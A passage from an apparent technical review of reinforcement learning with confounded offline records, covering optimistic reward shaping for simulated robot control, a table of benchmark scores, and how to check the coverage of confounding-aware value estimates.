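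A learner that can try out actions may still benefit from confounded records, because its own experience can correct them. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* uses such records to estimate an upper limit $\phi(s)$ on the value of each state. The formula mirrors the lower limit in Causal-DQN, but it assumes the best possible result for actions not taken. Optimism suits this setting because a learner that visits an overrated state will find out what it is worth. During practice in a simulator, the learner's reward becomes

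$$r'=r+\beta\,[\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s)]$$

so that it gains by moving towards promising states. Over a long run, the added terms cancel except for $-\beta\phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Errors in $\phi$ can therefore slow the learning down but cannot change which policy is best.

The researchers tested this in 18 settings based on six simulated robot tasks. Each setting hid one or more observations from both the learner and the records. The records contained two to four million steps per task. The table shows the best average scores in five settings. The comparison methods are ordinary online learning, online learning guided by values from conservative Q-learning, and a network with a memory of earlier observations.

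| Robot | Hidden from the learner | No guide | Conservative Q-learning as guide | Memory | Upper limit as guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Hopper | Angles of torso and joints | 304 | 557 | 460 | 305 |
| Half-cheetah | Angle of front tip | 2,013 | 2,039 | 7,957 | 2,055 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 3,640 | 3,766 | 1,105 | 4,295 |
| Ant | Rotation speed of torso | 3,750 | 3,190 | 1,225 | 2,963 |

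Guidance from the upper limit beat unguided learning in 15 of the 18 settings, though often by less than the variation between training runs. The ratio of guided to unguided scores averaged 1.29, compared with 0.85 for guidance from conservative Q-learning. Excluding one hopper setting, where the score rose from 372 to 1,442, lowers the 1.29 average to 1.14.

The half-cheetah result shows that missing information can be a bigger obstacle than confounded records. The learner's own actions don't depend on anything hidden from it, so practice is free of confounding. A memory can help it infer the missing angle, but memory failed on the more complex robots.

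The scores also don't show whether $\phi$ is an upper limit. To handle continuous movements, the software averages over the demonstrators' actions instead of taking the best one, and it considers only states near the current one. Either shortcut can push the estimate below the true value. Researchers could check this in a simulator by comparing $\phi$ with the returns of a well-trained policy.

### Whether anyone has tested the confounding estimate itself

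A search in December 2026 found no study that measured interventional values and counted how often they fell inside ranges based on an estimate of the uncertainty caused by confounding. The closest result for Pace and colleagues' method is their three-action experiment, where all three true values lay within two reported standard deviations of the estimates. Three values from one simulated data set are too few to estimate coverage. Chen and colleagues check coverage under hidden confounding, but for individual outcomes and using randomised data.

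A simulator makes such a check easy, but the result depends on which worlds the researcher simulates. Suppose an ensemble contains World 1 and World 2 in equal numbers. Its estimate of A's value is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the range within two standard deviations is 0.3 to 0.7. This range contains A's value in both worlds, but not in the third world from the earlier example, where A is worth 0.72. All three worlds produce the same records, so the ensemble's range is the same in each. Its coverage could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how often the researcher simulates the third world. Reporting coverage separately for each world would avoid this dependence.

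With real patients, the check also has to allow for chance in the trial. A value measured on 100 patients has a standard error of about 0.05, so a range that contains the true value will sometimes exclude the measured one. Each trial measures only a few values, and estimating coverage would take dozens, each with matching records of the same treatment.
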